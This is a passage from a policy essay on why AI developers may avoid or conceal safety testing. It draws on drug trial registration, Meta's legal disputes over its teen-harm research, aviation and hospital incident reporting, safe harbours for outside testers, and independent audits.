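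Animal studies fit the pattern less well. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent researchers reported larger benefits from these cholesterol drugs than industry-sponsored researchers. The industry papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though that difference could be chance. A plausible explanation for the smaller benefits in industry studies is that a company deciding whether to pay for a human trial loses money if its early results are too optimistic. AI developers have a similar reason to want accurate tests before release. The comparison with drugs therefore gives more reason to doubt what a company publishes about a finished product than what it learns privately about one in development.

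### What trial registration changed

A drug company could once run five trials, publish the two that went well and leave doctors unaware of the rest. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues showed how much this had distorted the evidence on antidepressants. They obtained the US drug regulator's reviews of 74 trials and looked for each trial in the medical journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive. Of the other 36, they had published three as negative and 11 in a form that made them look positive, and had left 22 unpublished.

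In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials unless the investigators had registered them publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many trials to post their results in a public database. Registration lets outsiders see when a trial's results are missing and check whether the investigators reported the outcome they had planned to measure.

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, when the public register opened, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration probably contributed, since investigators could no longer search their data for a flattering outcome, but better routine care may also have made it harder to show that new treatments helped. Because these trials were publicly funded, they provide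 little evidence about how registration affected companies.

Registration also needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials due under the US law, and only 41% had results posted on time. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* cautions that bias may remain in a study's design, choice of patients and analysis.

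Before training a model, a frontier developer could register its release tests by stating which tests it will run, what result would delay the release and when it will publish the results. That would make it harder to quietly drop a test with embarrassing results. Registration would suit the few tests that decide a release but not exploratory research, because many of the questions in exploratory research only arise during the work.

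Medicine has two advantages here that AI lacks. Turner could find the missing trials because a regulator already held the files, whereas no AI regulator receives every test. Drug trials also have fixed endpoints, such as death within five years, while an AI developer can choose among many definitions of deception or regurgitation and may replace the model within months. However, AI companies published safety tests for years before any law required them to, so they may be hiding a smaller share of their results than drug companies once did, though outsiders can't check this without a register.

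### Meta's lawyers and its research on teenagers

Meta has employed social scientists for more than a decade to study how its products affect people. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked some of their work, including a slide in which researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries.

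In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had altered or stopped research on children's use of virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said that a German teenager had described adults making sexual advances to his younger brother, and that a manager had told the team to delete the recording. Meta answered that the employees had combined a few examples into a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies since 2022 on social issues, including young people's safety, and that privacy law could require it to delete data about young children.

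The next month, a judge described documents that supported part of the employees' complaint, though they concerned different research. The District of Columbia was suing Meta over harm to teenagers and wanted four documents from 2022 and 2023 that Meta had handed over and then reclaimed as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia wrote in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that two contained advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harm because of litigation risk. The fourth concerned advice on a presentation that researchers planned to give executives.

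Williams applied an exception to privilege for advice that furthers crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had engaged in such misconduct, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

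In January 2026, two California courts both ruled the other way on the same documents. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

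In July, the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's order because it saw no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision leaves the courts in disagreement. Privilege also has limits in California. During a later trial in Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected some of Meta's redactions because they covered lawyers' business advice rather than legal advice, MLex (2026) reported.

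The documents are clearer evidence of lawyers trying to change research on harm than anything yet public about a frontier developer's safety research. But a lawyer's advice not to start a study can stay secret under the state court's ruling.

### How plaintiffs used the studies in 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta within two days in March 2026 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms*). By October, the company's recent penalties and settlements had reached $42 billion, according to *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026).

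| Month | Decision | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico jury | $375 million | Misleading users about safety |
| March | Los Angeles jury | $6 million, of which YouTube owes 30% | Negligent design and failure to warn |
| August | New Mexico judge | $567 million | Contributing to a public nuisance |
| August | Settlement with state attorneys general | Up to $17.1 billion | No admission of wrongdoing |
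| October | Penalty in a New Mexico privacy case | $25 billion | Misleading users about privacy |

Meta said it would appeal against the March verdicts and the nuisance judgment (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*). It also expects to win an appeal against the $25 billion penalty, and Olson writes that legal experts expect a court to reduce the penalty.

The plaintiffs used internal research mainly to contrast what Meta knew with what it told the public. In the states' Oakland trial, former engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed. The states also confronted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about his public promotion of the "Take a Break" feature. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026).

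Béjar told a jury in Tennessee that Meta had restricted the findings of one large study even inside the company (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). Jurors there also saw messages in which a senior Meta researcher called the states' allegations "somewhat hard to refute" (MLex, 2026).

Meta's lawyers argued that some of the research was outdated, misleading and taken out of context, according to *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026), an Indonesian news report. That may be true of individual documents, since a researcher's chat message is not a company finding. The argument is weaker against usage figures that Meta had collected itself.

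### Whether the verdicts discourage research

Some commentators think AI companies will conclude from these cases that they should not study harm. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports a growing concern that companies will cut back sensitive research. Kate Blocker of the nonprofit Children and Screens told reporters that companies might now regard continuing research as a liability. AI companies may be more exposed than Meta was. Olson reports that, according to legal experts, the US law shielding platforms from suits over their users' posts does not cover what a model writes.

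The usual reply is that juries punished Meta for concealment. WTOP News' *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube validate concerns long raised by parents* (2026) reported that the New Mexico jury found Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. At $5,000 per violation, the $375 million penalty implies 75,000 violations. The state would have had a much weaker case if Meta had been candid about the dangers. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that another New Mexico jury found Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about privacy and related matters.

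The reply works less well for the Los Angeles case, where jurors found the products negligently designed. Publishing a study would not have changed the design. Half of the $6 million in damages was punitive, awarded for "malice, oppression or fraud", according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Such conduct is harder to prove against a company that never studied the harm.

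Doing no research of its own would not have fully protected Meta either. New Mexico's investigators posed as children online and recorded the sexual approaches they received. Outside researchers also supplied evidence, according to NYU CCS's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Under these rulings, a company probably does best to study harm, fix what it can and describe the rest honestly. The second-best course, which is also cheaper, may be to study little and claim little about safety.

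AI developers would find that second course difficult because they sell their products partly on safety. Some have also voluntarily published awkward figures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million users. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. But OpenAI released the estimate alongside tests in which a newer model responded better, so the example doesn't show that it would disclose a problem it couldn't fix.

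Meta's experience is most relevant to research on people who use deployed models, because those people are potential plaintiffs. It is less relevant to tests of whether an unreleased model could help make a weapon, because those tests involve no injured users.

### Protected reports in aviation and hospitals

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier and told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to circulate such warnings.

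Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which cannot fine them or suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information, add reports to a public database and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish violations, may not use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty if the person broke the rule inadvertently, reported within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years.

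This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports about them. The FAA's rule also doesn't stop a passenger from suing, or from using radar recordings, maintenance records or testimony about the same event.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system. It is harder to prove that the reports save lives. Fatal accidents on US airlines have become rare since 1976, but better training and cockpit warning systems also contributed. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often a given mistake occurs.

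Congress tried a related approach for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which compares cases from many hospitals. The analysis is then privileged in lawsuits, with narrow exceptions that include some criminal cases. Patients' medical records and documents the hospital keeps for other purposes remain available to courts.

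Lawyers still dispute which documents belong in which group. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that the federal law did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse incidents. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This is much weaker evidence that the law works than a measured fall in injuries would be.

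### Protected reporting for AI incidents

California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law covers only the most serious incidents. It exempts the reports from public records requests but does not make them privileged in a lawsuit.

A law modelled on the hospital privilege could weaken the legal incentive not to test. A developer would send its analysis of a failure or near miss to an independent body, and that analysis would be protected from discovery. Logs, test results and training records would stay open to discovery. Otherwise, a developer could hide evidence from a novelist who is suing it by filing that evidence with the independent body.

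The compromise would do least for research on copied text, because the damaging fact is often the test result itself, such as the percentage of a book that a model can recite. Protecting that result would deprive authors of evidence, but without protection developers would still have a reason not to run the test. Legislators could protect only tests that a company would not have run without the protection, but courts would struggle to identify those tests.

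Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of aircraft, so removing a name usually hides the reporter. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an account of an unusual failure would often reveal the company. Pilots have a personal interest in preventing the next crash, while an AI company would be reporting on a product it sells. The aviation scheme may suit individual researchers better than companies, particularly if the body receiving their reports has no power to punish anyone.

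### A safe harbour for outside testers

AI developers' terms of service often forbid testing that reveals flaws, so outside researchers who do it may lose their accounts or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test products in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. They also suggested that universities or nonprofits could help vet researchers, so that companies couldn't approve only researchers friendly to them.

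People who test AI products for copied material have already run into this problem. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was examining whether its image generator reproduced film stills. But Ahmed and colleagues tested four products for copied books and published the results, so the lack of a general safe harbour doesn't stop all such work. It is more likely to deter people without a university's lawyers to support them.

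A company gives up little by offering a safe harbour, and one that welcomes security research has little reason to refuse. But a safe harbour protects the tester, not the developer. Authors could still use a published finding in court, so companies have the least reason to offer one for copyright tests. It also would not give outsiders access to conversation logs, unreleased models or the results of internal tests.

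### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits of frontier developers, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by declining to invite outside reviewers. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, who pays them and who reads their reports.

Meta's settlement with the states offers one model. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on an auditor, which will have access to staff, raw data and internal documents and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential,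 so parents are unlikely to see the data.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters as much as the access they get. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a model, but an AI auditor who hopes for next year's contract would also be tempted to report favorable results.

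Auditors also need to check more than whether a developer follows its own safety policy. They could ask for a list of the studies that researchers proposed and managers refused, with the reasons for each refusal. Lawyers might claim privilege over some of the reasons, as Meta's did, but the list itself would be harder to withhold. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could ask for this list without waiting for the next audit.
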